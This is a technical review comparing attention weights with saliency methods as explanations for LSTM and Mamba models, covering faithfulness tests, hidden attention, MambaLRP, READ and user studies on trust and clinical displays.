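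Mohankumar and colleagues repeated the shuffling test of Jain and Wallace. Shuffling changed the plain LSTM's output very little on several datasets, but changed the outputs of the diversity and orthogonal LSTMs substantially. They also removed hidden states in order of attention, as Serrano and Smith had done. On several datasets, the plain LSTM's decision flipped only after a large fraction of the states had been removed, while the modified LSTMs' decisions flipped much sooner. In question answering, however, the plain LSTM's decision also flipped quickly, because the model already attended to the answer word.

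Another test is closer to what users want to know because it concerns words rather than hidden states. For each LSTM, the researchers trained a second model to select a small set of words from which the LSTM could still predict the correct label. They then added up the attention on those words.

| Dataset | Plain LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Correlation of attention with gradients, plain → diversity |
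|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 35% on 24% | 62% on 18% | 0.71 → 0.83 |
| IMDb | 47% on 22% | 76% on 17% | 0.80 → 0.89 |
| Yelp reviews | 44% on 17% | 57% on 16% | 0.55 → 0.79 |
| Amazon reviews | 35% on 16% | 40% on 24% | 0.43 → 0.77 |
| Tweets about side effects of drugs | 28% on 23% | 76% on 31% | 0.65 → 0.80 |

*Share of attention on the selected words, and the share of the text that they make up. The last column is Pearson's correlation.*

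On SST, the selected words received about 1.5 times their proportional share of the attention in the plain LSTM and 3.5 times in the diversity LSTM. This is the paper's best evidence that the weights became more faithful. The result did not hold on Amazon reviews, where attention on the selected words rose slightly but the number of selected words rose by half, so they received less attention relative to their number than in the plain LSTM.

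Across all 14 datasets, the average correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.54 to 0.76. On SNLI, the task with sentence pairs, it fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

The diversity LSTM's heatmaps also looked better to people. Its attention to punctuation fell to 3.1% on Yelp, 13.8% on Amazon and 3.4% on Quora, and on the four sentiment datasets it gave adjectives on average 49% more attention than the plain LSTM did. In a test of plausibility, fifteen computer science graduates compared the two networks' heatmaps on 200 examples from each of four datasets. They preferred the diversity LSTM's heatmap as an explanation in 72.3% of cases for Yelp, 62.2% for SNLI, 88.4% for Quora and 99.0% for the one-fact bAbI questions.

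A year later, Bouwman, Li and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Reproducibility study*, re-examined whether more diverse hidden states make these networks more transparent, and published their code.

### Keeping each hidden state close to its word

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, start from a related diagnosis. A classifier's training objective gives the network no reason to keep information about each word, so the hidden state at "film" may contain the verdict on the whole review and almost nothing about "film". Making the states differ from one another would not necessarily fix this. They therefore tried to strengthen the link between each hidden state hₜ and the embedding eₜ of the word at the same position, in a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's:

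- Concatenation attaches the embedding to the hidden state, and a residual connection adds it.
- Tying adds the average squared distance ‖hₜ − eₜ‖² to the loss, multiplied by a constant.
- Masked language modelling hides 15% of the words and trains the encoder to predict each one from the hidden state at its position, alongside the classification task.

They then shuffled the attention weights of the trained networks.

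| Dataset | Ordinary BiLSTM | Concatenation | Tying | Masked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 / −5.0 | 83.7 / −4.7 | 83.5 / −18.0 | 82.8 / −15.6 |
| News articles (AG News) | 95.9 / −3.9 | 95.9 / −2.6 | 95.0 / −14.6 | 95.2 / −6.6 |
| Baseball and hockey posts | 90.9 / −14.1 | 91.3 / −28.2 | 91.4 / −43.2 | 91.5 / −66.0 |
| IMDb | 88.3 / −13.4 | 88.3 / −14.0 | 87.1 / −43.3 | 87.5 / −26.5 |
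| Discharge summaries, type of anaemia | 92.4 / −22.4 | 92.8 / −22.2 | 91.3 / −27.6 | 89.7 / −37.7 |

*F1 in % with additive attention / change in points after shuffling the weights.*

Tying and masked words made the predictions depend much more on the attention weights, while lowering F1 by at most three points. Concatenation increased this dependence only for the baseball and hockey posts. It guarantees that each hidden state contains information about its own word, but this is not enough to make attention faithful, because the output layer can still use the other part of the vector instead of the embedding. The BiLSTM has spread the evidence in that part as before.

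The same problem limits another of Tutek and Šnajder's measurements, the estimated mutual information between embeddings and hidden states. On IMDb, it rose from 2.5 in the ordinary network to 3.7 with masked words and 5.2 with tying. But a residual connection raised it to 5.0, and they report that changing the weights affected networks with residual connections much as it affected those with concatenation.

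Their most direct evidence of how each hidden state pushes the prediction comes from passing that state through the output layer alone. This gives the probability the network would predict if the state had all the attention. In the ordinary BiLSTM, most words in their example sentence, including neutral ones, had nearly the same probability as the final prediction. With tying, the neutral words stayed near 50% and only a few words stood out. For correct predictions on AG News, the average probability per word was 0.89 in the ordinary network and 0.62 with tying. On SST, the averages were 0.71 and 0.59. This test addresses the weakness of conicity, which ignores the output layer.

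However, the drops in F1 exaggerate the effect on the predictions. With equal attention weights, the tied network's F1 on IMDb dropped from 87.1 to 30.9, which is lower than random guessing would give, probably because the network labelled most reviews negative. If most hidden states lie close to the boundary between the two classes, their average gives an output close to the boundary, and a small bias can then put almost every review on the same side. In one case (anaemia, with tying and dot-product attention), F1 fell to zero.

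Shuffling attention weights can also have little effect because the weights are equal, rather than because the hidden states are similar. In Tutek and Šnajder's first experiments, dot-product attention always settled on equal weights, so shuffling did nothing in any of the networks. They solved this by drawing the query's starting values from a wider distribution.

They also ran preliminary tests with deeper networks. On IMDb, shuffling lowered the ordinary BiLSTM's score by 13.4 points with one layer but only 1.4 with three. For the tied network, the drop shrank from 43.3 points to 21.3. Extra layers therefore seem to make the problem worse and tying less effective, although the results for masked words followed no clear pattern.

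### Faithful weights or better test scores?

The shuffling test is weak evidence of faithfulness for these networks, because the training changes almost exactly what the test measures. Once the hidden states push the output differently, shuffling the weights has to change the output. But the weights can still rank the states wrongly, as in the earlier three-step example. Neither conicity nor tying trains the attention layer to put the largest weight on the largest contribution.

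The removal test is also limited because Mohankumar and colleagues compared removal in order of attention only with removal in random order, and attention often beat a random order in Serrano and Smith's ordinary networks too. Decisions may also flip sooner in the modified LSTMs simply because fewer states hold the evidence, which would improve the results of any reasonable ranking. A more convincing experiment would compare deleting actual words in order of attention with deleting them in order of attention times gradient, using the same diversity LSTM.

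The diversity LSTM's hidden states also mix information from different words. The diversity LSTM answered every one-fact bAbI question correctly, while the non-mixing encoder answered 42% correctly. Finding where Sandra is requires connecting "Sandra" with "garden", so the hidden state the network attends to must still combine several words. A heatmap that highlights only "garden" leaves out part of what the answer depends on. This is hard to avoid, because a network whose hidden states each contained only their own word would lose the advantage of being recurrent.

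Tutek and Šnajder write that their method is "by no means foolproof" and call for tests on texts where people have marked the relevant words. Such tests would mostly measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Their definition of a faithful heatmap has the same problem, since it requires attention to fall on words that a human reader considers relevant.

Jukić and colleagues provide some independent support. They trained BiLSTMs with either the conicity penalty or tying, then compared saliency methods with each other but not with attention. On SST, the average Pearson correlation between the methods rose from 0.65 to 0.90 with the conicity penalty and to 0.86 with tying. On IMDb, it rose from 0.72 to 0.80 with tying but fell to 0.64 with the conicity penalty. They suggest that mixed hidden states cause problems for saliency methods as well as for attention. If so, the modified networks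 are easier to explain in general, and a developer who trains one has less reason to rely on attention, because the saliency scores have become more consistent too.

Neither method appears to have become common in recurrent networks. The closest recent method is in *Efficient Neural Controlled Differential Equations via Attentive Kernel Smoothing* (2026), which penalises similarity between several sets of attention weights in a continuous-time counterpart of recurrent networks. The penalty made the sets more diverse, but in one version of the model it lowered accuracy at recognising hand gestures from 92.05% to 87.50%. Because it acts on the attention weights, whereas conicity and tying act on the hidden states, it could make the heatmaps differ without making the prediction depend more on them.

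## Attention weights derived from state-space models such as Mamba

The attention weights discussed so far come from an attention layer that a developer added to the network. In selective state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, similar weights follow from the recurrence itself. Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced the best-known of these models, Mamba, in 2023, and developers now use such models for language, images, video and medical scans. They suit long inputs because their computing time grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, while a standard Transformer's grows with the square of that length.

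A state-space layer runs a separate recurrence for each channel, that is, for each coordinate of its input vectors. In the simplest case, the state of a channel is a single number:

hₜ = aₜ hₜ₋₁ + bₜ xₜ

yₜ = cₜ hₜ

The decay coefficient aₜ determines how much of the old state the layer keeps, the input coefficient bₜ determines how much of the current input it adds, and the output coefficient cₜ determines how the state affects the output yₜ. "Selective" means that the layer computes these coefficients from the input vector at step t, so it can store one word and ignore the next. An LSTM's gates also depend on the previous hidden state, and its memory cell passes through tanh before the output. The Mamba recurrence has neither feature, so it is linear once its coefficients are fixed.

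### Unrolling the recurrence

Substituting each state into the next gives the output at step 3 as a weighted sum of the inputs:

y₃ = c₃a₃a₂b₁ x₁ + c₃a₃b₂ x₂ + c₃b₃ x₃

In general, the weight from step j to step t is

wₜⱼ = cₜ · (aₜ aₜ₋₁ ⋯ aⱼ₊₁) · bⱼ

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2025) derived these weights for Mamba and called them hidden attention. For example, a channel might have decays a₂ = 0.9 and a₃ = 0.5 and an output coefficient c₃ = 2.

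| Step | Input | Input coefficient | Decay up to step 3 | Weight | Contribution to y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2.0 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The contributions add up to 0.4. Running the recurrence step by step gives states of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.2, and twice the last state is also 0.4.

The product of decays resembles the product of forget gates that makes gradients fade in an LSTM, but here it is part of an exact weight and not only of a gradient. If it is 0.005, then only 0.5% of what the early input added to the state is left. (One can unroll an LSTM's memory cell in the same way, but the resulting weights multiply candidate values that already depend on earlier hidden states.)

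### How hidden attention differs from an attention layer

Unlike softmax weights, the weights in the example include a negative value and add up to 1.1. One weight can also rise without lowering the others.

Each channel also has its own set of weights. The smallest version of Vision Mamba, which reads an image as a sequence of patches, has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable Transformer has three attention heads. That is too many sets of weights to inspect individually, so Ali and colleagues average them across channels. But if a patch has a weight of 0.9 in one channel and −0.9 in another, the two average to zero even though both channels may affect the prediction.

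The weights are exact only for the inputs of one recurrence, which are not the original words or patches. Before the recurrence, a Mamba layer applies a short convolution that mixes each position with the few before it. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, measured this mixing in VideoMamba, which classifies video clips, and found that the current position had only 32% of the convolution's weight on average. The layer then applies a nonlinear function, SiLU, and Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, point out that this rules out an exact division among the original tokens. They get an approximate one by applying SiLU to each token's part separately. When they instead removed SiLU and retrained the model, the division became exact within a layer. Even then, every layer after the first receives vectors that earlier layers have mixed, just as an attention layer on top of a BiLSTM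 receives vectors that the BiLSTM has mixed.

The objection to holding RETAIN's attention weights fixed applies here too, because the coefficients depend on the inputs. In the example, setting the second input to zero with fixed coefficients would raise the output from 0.4 to 1.2. But a₂ depends on that input. If removing the input lowered a₂ from 0.9 to 0.1, the output would stay at 2 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.4, even though the input's contribution is −0.8.

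### Hidden attention on images

Ali and colleagues tested three kinds of map on Vision Mamba. Raw attention averages the hidden attention over channels and layers. Attention rollout multiplies the layers' maps together to follow information through the network. Their own method, Mamba-Attribution, first multiplies the weights in each layer by a gradient for the class of interest and sets negative results to zero.

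They blacked out between 10% and 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs and measured the area under the accuracy curve. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, a lower score was better, and Mamba-Attribution scored 16.6, raw attention 17.3 and rollout 18.8. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, a higher score was better, and rollout scored 41.9, Mamba-Attribution 39.6 and raw attention 34.0. Adding the gradient therefore helped to find the pixels that mattered most but not those that mattered least. The test did not include a saliency method that works without hidden attention.

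Ali and colleagues compared hidden attention with a saliency method, MambaLRP, in a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness that measured how well the maps matched the outlines of objects in photographs. Mamba-Attribution classified 74.7% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 71.2% for MambaLRP and 71.0% for rollout.

Much of this result comes from setting negative values to zero. Without that step, Mamba-Attribution's pixel accuracy fell to 68.2%. However, the step also prevents the map from showing evidence against a prediction, which the signs of hidden attention might have helped to reveal.

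### MambaLRP and the removal tests

Rezaei Jafari et al. (2024) adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to Mamba in *MambaLRP*. They started from gradient times input and looked for the places where the scores stop adding up to the output. The most important was the recurrence, because its coefficients depend on the input. An ordinary gradient includes this dependence, which adds an extra term to the total. MambaLRP removes the term by treating the coefficients as constants. It also has a rule for SiLU, and at the gate that multiplies the recurrence's output, it assigns half of the relevance to each factor.

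In the three-step example, MambaLRP would give the inputs exactly the contributions in the table. Inside the recurrence, it therefore uses the same weights as hidden attention. It also accounts for the value of each input, the sign of its effect and the path through later layers to the prediction.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed inputs in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area means the ranking better separates important inputs from unimportant ones.

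| Method | Sentences about films | Medical biographies | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.007 | −0.037 | −0.001 |
| Gradient times input | −0.043 | −1.434 | −0.018 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 | 1.217 |
| Hidden attention, rollout | 0.452 | 2.241 | 2.427 |
| Hidden attention with gradients | 0.341 | 5.326 | 2.676 |
| Relevance propagation without the Mamba rules | 0.820 | 5.305 | 2.548 |
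| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 4.715 |

*The text results are for a Mamba language model with 2.8 billion parameters, the image results for Vision Mamba.*

Hidden attention generally did better than the gradient methods here, and MambaLRP did better than hidden attention. But in the smallest language model, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, scored higher on the film sentences (1.377) than hidden attention with gradients (1.190). Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had to write their own version of hidden attention for the language models because no code was available, so its text results depend partly on their choices.

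Holding the coefficients constant was essential to MambaLRP's success. Without that rule, its score on photographs fell from 4.715 to 0.144. Fixed coefficients therefore ranked inputs far better than this gradient did, even though they leave out part of an input's effect. This does not refute the objection to fixed weights. The gradient covers only tiny changes in an input, not its removal, so the omitted effect could still be large.

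Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used MambaLRP to examine a language model's correct answer. Asked for a passkey hidden in a long text, the model produced 6300, but the relevance scores pointed to an earlier sentence about taking a key to room 6300. Deleting that sentence would be a simple way to check whether the model depended on it.

### A copying task with a known answer

Pitorro and Treviso trained small Mamba models to copy a sequence, so that the correct explanation for each output token is the matching token in the source. Hidden attention ranked the matching token well, with an AUC of 0.84. MambaLRP had an AUC of 0.40, which is worse than random guessing. Their own method, LaTIM, multiplies the weights by the vectors they apply to and measures the length of the result. It had an AUC of 0.88.

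This reverses the ranking from the removal tests, but the copying test treats only the matching token as relevant. A model may also need the token it has just written to find its place in the source. In their passkey experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that MambaLRP usually ranked the preceding token highest. If it did the same here, it would score lower for identifying a token the model used. Pitorro and Treviso's task is therefore good evidence that hidden attention can show where a copied token came from, but weaker evidence that MambaLRP is unfaithful.

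### READ: explanations for video

Trędowicz and colleagues turned the unrolled recurrence into READ, an explanation method for VideoMamba. The model classifies a clip from a special class token. One of the two scans in each layer reads the clip backwards and ends at this token, so the state there is an exact sum of contributions from all the frames. READ calculates each contribution and measures how far it pushes the output towards the chosen class. It then corrects for the convolution, keeps the 96 most influential channels in each layer and reduces scores where contributions cancel.

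READ needs only the weights that lead to the class token. Storing all the hidden attention for a 16-frame clip would take 1.3 terabytes, so Trędowicz and colleagues did not test Ali and colleagues' method. For the largest VideoMamba they tested, a memory-saving version of READ needed 0.06 gigabytes more than an ordinary prediction, while a fast version of MambaLRP needed 7 gigabytes more.

The methods were tested by restoring the highest-ranked parts of a clip to a blank video and, separately, by removing them from the complete video. The score is the area under the restoration curve minus the area under the removal curve.

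| Method | Hand actions (Something-Something) | Human actions (Kinetics-400) | Household and other tasks (COIN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.025 / −0.031 | −0.024 / −0.029 | −0.018 / −0.032 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.081 / 0.205 | 0.074 / 0.236 | 0.138 / 0.250 |
| MambaLRP | 0.184 / 0.451 | 0.139 / 0.536 | 0.253 / 0.564 |
| READ | 0.154 / 0.364 | 0.144 / 0.433 | 0.298 / 0.467 |

*Score for ranking whole frames / for ranking regions within frames, with the middle-sized VideoMamba.*

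READ ranked frames better than MambaLRP on two of the three datasets, though its lead on Kinetics-400 was small. MambaLRP ranked regions better on all three. With the smallest VideoMamba, MambaLRP also ranked frames better on every dataset. Both methods clearly beat integrated gradients.

COIN also records when each step of a task begins and ends. READ's highest-scoring frame fell within the annotated step in 53% to 59% of clips, depending on model size. MambaLRP's did so in 47% to 50%, about the same as random scores. The annotations show where people see the step, so this is again closer to a test of plausibility.

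With the middle-sized model, MambaLRP gave its highest score to the first frame in 67% of Kinetics-400 clips, compared with 28% for READ and 6% expected by chance. Trędowicz and colleagues describe this preference as a bias caused by the scan order. The backward scan reaches the first frame just before the class token, so that frame's contribution has decayed least. But if the model does rely more on the first frame for this reason, a faithful explanation should score that frame higher. READ partly divides out this positional advantage when it scores frames, so its lower figure is partly a result of its scoring method.

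### What determines the coefficients and gates

READ holds fixed both the coefficients and the gate that multiplies the recurrence's output. Trędowicz and colleagues examined both by processing one clip with values taken from another. With the other clip's gates, the model predicted the other clip's class in 88% of 40 pairs on Something-Something and 92% on Kinetics-400. With the other clip's decay, input and output coefficients, it did so in at most 2%.

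They take this as support for READ, which includes the gate as a multiplier. However, a gate in a later layer depends on what earlier layers extracted from the video, and READ does not count the frames' influence on the gate. The coefficients also matter, since after the swap the model's outputs had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.32 with those for the clip it was processing. The borrowed coefficients disrupted the prediction without carrying over the other clip's class.

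In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) tried to attribute part of the change in output to the coefficients themselves. Their method compares an image with reference images of random noise. When an input and its coefficient both differ from the reference, it splits their joint effect equally between them. The shares add up exactly to the difference in output.

MambaLIFT scored 4.16 and 3.81 in a removal test on two sizes of VMamba, another image model, compared with 3.88 and 3.72 for MambaLRP. Integrated gradients with the same references scored 2.54 and 2.68. MambaLIFT's small lead over MambaLRP mostly disappeared when Kakati and Puhan replaced pixels with a blurred version of the image instead of its average colour. They did not test hidden attention.

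They also reset the coefficients in one layer at a time to their reference values. The effect on the output had a correlation of −0.09 with the credit MambaLIFT gave those coefficients. In a similar experiment, MambaLIFT attributed 30% of the difference in output to information carried from one step to later ones, yet blocking this information throughout the network raised the output for the predicted class.

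## Which explanation serves which user

A developer looking for a fault in a network and a doctor deciding whether to act on a prediction may see the same heatmap but use it differently. Bastings and Filippova argue that developers should use saliency methods. The evidence on other users is mixed, partly because each study measures something different.

### The argument for saliency

Bastings and Filippova wrote a position paper without experiments of their own. Their argument has four premises:

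1. People who present attention as an explanation usually want to show which inputs mattered most for one prediction.
2. The intended user is usually a developer, who needs a faithful explanation and cares less about a plausible one.
3. Saliency methods typically cover the whole calculation from the word embeddings to the output. Attention weights describe one point in it, where each hidden state may already mix several words.
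4. Attention weights come free with the prediction, but a gradient takes only one backward pass and one line of code.

They conclude that nobody can make a case for attention given this goal and user. They also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients instead of using the gradients directly.

The first premise fits the debate of 2019. Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Wiegreffe and Pinter all asked whether attention weights faithfully show how much each input was responsible for a prediction. But people also have other goals. A hospital researcher may want to know how a patient's risk would change with a different treatment, which neither kind of heatmap shows. Bastings and Filippova accept that other goals may call for other methods, such as counterfactual analysis. They also defend research into what attention does inside a model, such as the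 functions of a Transformer's attention heads. Saliency scores for words can't replace attention weights in such research, because the researchers are studying the weights themselves.

The premise about developers is weaker, since some researchers offer attention weights to clinicians, as with the network that predicts hospital stays after spine surgery. But the argument hardly depends on that premise. A doctor who takes a heatmap as the reason for a prediction needs it to be faithful as much as a developer does, and usually has fewer ways to check it. The doctor must also be able to understand the heatmap quickly, which the argument leaves out.

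The third premise is correct but doesn't guarantee a good explanation. In Ismail and colleagues' test, an LSTM's gradients still highlighted noise instead of the informative pattern. Bastings and Filippova concede that some saliency methods are unreliable and don't endorse a particular one. A developer who follows their advice still has to choose a method that works on recurrent networks, such as relevance propagation with the rule that assigns no relevance to gates.

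They also concede that a list of scores explains a prediction only in a very narrow sense. Separate scores for "not" and "funny" don't show that the network combined the two words. Attention weights have the same limitation, so it isn't a reason to prefer them.

Gradients and gradient times input take only the one backward pass described in the fourth premise. Relevance propagation also takes one backward pass, but a developer has to program special rules for it. Leave-one-out and integrated gradients take much more computation. These differences rarely matter to a developer examining a few predictions of a small LSTM, but they could matter in a system that explains every prediction as it appears.

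For developers, the argument is convincing if they use a saliency method that has done well on similar networks. But they can still use the attention weights. In removal tests by Serrano and Smith and by Liu and colleagues, multiplying each weight by its gradient gave better results than the weights alone.

### Word alignment in translation

Translation allows a practical comparison because people can mark which source words correspond to each word of a translation. In *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) trained LSTM, convolutional and Transformer networks to translate between English and German, French or Romanian. They then fed human translations through the networks and aligned each word with the source words that scored highest. They checked these alignments against human ones for 248 to 508 sentences per language pair.

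Ding and colleagues applied gradient times input to the probability of each translated word. They also tried SmoothGrad, averaging the scores over 30 copies of the sentence with noise added to the word embeddings.

| Source of the alignment | LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 36.9 / 25.8 / 40.9 | 37.5 / 22.0 / 39.1 | 42.3 / 33.8 / 43.3 |
| Average size of the gradient | 33.5 / 23.5 / 37.5 | 35.3 / 21.1 / 38.6 | 43.7 / 39.9 / 35.5 |
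| Gradient times input | 38.6 / 30.4 / 42.8 | 26.8 / 11.9 / 29.8 | 77.4 / 74.5 / 71.0 |
| Gradient times input with SmoothGrad | 23.7 / 13.8 / 32.0 | 22.3 / 8.5 / 27.2 | 29.0 / 15.3 / 32.7 |

*Alignment error rate in % for German / French / Romanian, combining both directions of translation. Lower is better.*

With SmoothGrad, saliency clearly beat attention in all three networks. In the LSTM, SmoothGrad lowered saliency's error rate by 9 to 13 points. Averaging alone can't explain this drop, because averaging the LSTM's attention weights over noisy copies of the input in the same way raised their error rate.

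But the result weakens the claim that saliency needs only one backward pass. In the LSTM, gradient times input, calculated once, did worse than attention. The size of the gradient did slightly better than attention here, but slightly worse in five of six translation directions when the LSTM generated its own translations. Clearly outperforming attention took 30 gradients for each translated word, or 600 for a 20-word sentence.

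Ding and colleagues also explain why attention is limited however well a network is trained. Suppose the next word of a translation could be either "house" or "garden", which correspond to different source words. The network calculates its attention weights before it chooses a word, so the weights are the same for both. The gradient is different for each word because it is calculated from that word's probability. The same is true of the classes in a classifier.

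A translator who wants to see which words correspond should therefore prefer the SmoothGrad alignments. The error rates are weaker evidence for a developer who wants to know which input words affect the output, because an output word can depend on words other than the one it translates. For example, when "the door" is translated into German, the choice of "die" over "der" or "das" depends on the noun. A faithful explanation of "die" might highlight "door", but a human aligner would link "die" to "the" and count this as an error. Ding and colleagues themselves advise against using word alignment as a benchmark for saliency methods, because alignments are ambiguous.

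### Guessing what a network predicted

*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) compared attention with saliency by showing people the words each method ranked highest. The study used recurrent classifiers like those in the debate. Of its four annotators, two worked on film reviews and two on sentence pairs. For each of 200 reviews, the annotators saw only five words, in random order, and guessed whether the review was positive or negative. For each of 200 sentence pairs, they saw the second sentence in full and four words from the first. Annotators could mark any guess as unsure.

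| How the words were chosen | Film reviews (IMDB) | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 89.25 / 23 | 72.00 / 25 |
| Gradient times input, ignoring the sign | 73.50 / 17 | 65.75 / 32 |
| Repeatedly erasing the most attended word | 89.25 / 5 | 72.50 / 25 |

*Percentage of guesses that matched the network's prediction / percentage marked as unsure.*

People guessed the network's prediction correctly more often with attention than with gradient times input, by almost 16 points on film reviews and 6 on sentence pairs. On the film reviews, though, they were also unsure more often with attention. The erasure method did as well as attention, but it relies on attention to choose words. It blanks out the most attended word, runs the network again and repeats the process, so its choices overlap heavily with those of attention.

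The comparison also uses a saliency method that is weak on LSTMs. Treviso and Martins did not test integrated gradients or relevance propagation. They ignored the sign of the gradient scores, so some of the five words may have counted against the prediction, which can also happen with attention.

Their translation experiment had a similar result. A second network had to guess the next word of a translation from the words before it and one source word. It succeeded 63% of the time when the source word was selected using attention, 35% when it was selected using gradient times input, and 22% without a source word. Ding and colleagues also found that gradient times input did worse than attention in an LSTM until they added SmoothGrad, so the two sets of results are compatible, although they look contradictory.

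Successful guesses are evidence of plausibility, as Treviso and Martins acknowledge, and not of faithfulness. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, add that an explanation can give away the answer. For example, a method could highlight the first word of every negative review and the second word of every positive one. Anyone who knew this code would always guess correctly without learning anything about how the network works.

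Treviso and Martins jointly trained one network to choose words from the input and another to guess the model's prediction from those words. On sentence pairs, the second network guessed correctly 93.5% of the time, but people given the same words were right only 58% of the time. The two networks may have developed signals that people couldn't read, even though the training included measures to prevent this.

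Pruthi and colleagues avoid the problem by showing explanations only during training. A student learns to imitate a model from examples with highlighted words, then predicts the model's output on new examples without highlights. When people had highlighted the words behind their own judgments of 600 film reviews, the highlights raised a student's accuracy at predicting those judgments from 75.5% to 81.5%.

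Among explanation methods, attention and integrated gradients helped student models most, while plain gradients and LIME helped least. This supports using attention as an explanation, but also shows that the choice of saliency method matters. Because the students were machine-learning models, it is uncertain whether people would benefit in the same way. In an earlier study with people, each person could learn from only 16 or 32 examples, and many differences between methods were not statistically significant.

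### Preferred highlights

People can also judge which highlights best support a known label. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) compares a network with ordinary attention to one whose attention was trained on sentences that people had marked as reasons for a film review's label. Crowd workers saw two copies of a review with its label, each with three highlighted sentences, and chose the copy whose highlights supported the label better. Both networks had classified all 166 reviews correctly.

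Workers preferred supervised attention for 43% of the reviews and ordinary attention for 20%, and judged the two equal for 36%. In a separate comparison, they preferred ordinary attention to random sentences for 57% of the reviews and random sentences for 16%. Ordinary attention often picked sentences about the plot, while supervised attention picked opinions such as "the performances are absolutely breathtaking".

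Strout and colleagues measured preferences and reported no completion times, although Bastings and Filippova cite their study as evidence that supervised attention helps people finish a task faster. The study also used convolutional rather than recurrent networks and did not include a saliency method.

In the reviews that both networks got wrong, supervised attention tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while ordinary attention more often highlighted sentences that supported the correct one. This is the most useful observation about over-reliance, because a user who read only the highlights would find the supervised network's mistakes more convincing. Strout and colleagues warn that they had too few such cases to be sure. If the pattern holds, the highlights people prefer could make errors harder to notice. Similarly, a preference for the diversity LSTM's heatmaps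 doesn't show that they help anyone catch a mistake.

### Trust and over-reliance

An explanation should raise a user's trust when the model is right and lower it when the model is wrong. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, measured both effects with 180 students who had no background in computer vision. The "attention based explanations" they tested were maps from saliency methods, including relevance propagation, SmoothGrad and LIME, for a convolutional network that identified birds, and none came from an attention layer.

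Akula and Zhu divided the students into nine groups. One group saw only images and predictions, and the others also saw one kind of explanation each. The students then judged whether the network would classify various images correctly, which gave two scores:

justified positive trust = share of the network's correct predictions that the student expected to be correct

justified negative trust = share of its wrong predictions that the student expected to be wrong

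Akula and Zhu measure appropriate reliance by adding a student's scores on the two measures. A student who trusts every prediction scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who tosses a coin scores about 50% on both. Both sums are about 100%, and a student can exceed that only by telling correct predictions from wrong ones.

None of the saliency groups differed significantly from the group without explanations on either score or their sum. With about 20 students per group, the study could have missed a small benefit. But students scored significantly higher with two other kinds of explanation, one based on concepts such as stripes and one showing what change to an image would alter the prediction. In a further test, saliency maps did not help students judge which of three networks was the most reliable.

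These results count against showing saliency maps to untrained people in the hope that they will spot errors. They apply less to developers, who know how to interpret a map and can test it by changing the input. It is uncertain whether maps over words or medical events would work better than maps over images.

Asking people how much they trust a prediction is easier but less informative. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes a study in which 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated whether gradient maps from three image classifiers gave enough information and whether each map made them trust the classification. High ratings can show that people find a map convincing, but a convincing map of a wrong prediction leads to over-reliance.

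### Displays for clinicians

In medicine, users may need a tool that lets them do more than read scores. Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2018) worked with medical experts to build one, *RetainVis*. It is built around RetainEX, a version of RETAIN that reads a patient's visits in both directions and accounts for the time between them. On Korean insurance records, RetainEX predicted heart failure with an AUC of 0.954, compared with 0.905 for RETAIN.

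RetainVis shows each patient as a row of boxes, one per visit, coloured from blue to red by the visit's total contribution to the predicted risk. Opening a patient's record shows the contribution of every diagnosis, drug and treatment. Users can add or delete codes or move a visit to another date, and the network recalculates the risk and all the contributions.

The network recalculates its attention weights after each edit, so the change in risk includes effects that RETAIN's contribution formula leaves out, such as the effect of the time between visits. This kind of editor could work with any network, whether its display uses attention or saliency.

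Kwon and colleagues illustrate the tool with a fictitious analyst, Jane, who examines a real patient with heart failure whose predicted risk is only 0.076. She suspects that several injuries in the record caused the error, so she deletes them and the related drugs. She also moves some visits closer together and sets the network to give more weight to high blood pressure and three other codes. After retraining, the predicted risk is 0.600. But Jane changed both the record and the network, so the higher risk doesn't confirm that the injuries caused the error. She also knew the diagnosis, which a doctor using the tool to predict heart failure would not.

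The medical experts had doubts about using the full tool in practice. One said that contribution scores would give doctors more information to check, which could slow their decisions instead of helping. Another found parts of the display hard to interpret at first. The experts would have preferred a simple display that highlights a few important visits and shows the reasons on request. Kwon and colleagues had expected more information to lead to more precise diagnoses, but they now suggest the full tool for researchers and a simpler version for clinicians.

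RetainVis's developers acknowledge that they did not test whether it helps users solve problems. Clinicians therefore have mostly indirect evidence for choosing between attention and saliency. Treviso and Martins compared the two in a study with people but did not measure speed, trust or over-reliance. Strout and colleagues tested only attention, and Akula and Zhu did not test it at all. A direct test would give doctors the same predictions with attention weights, with saliency scores or with no explanation, and record how long they took, how often they were right and how often they followed a wrong prediction.
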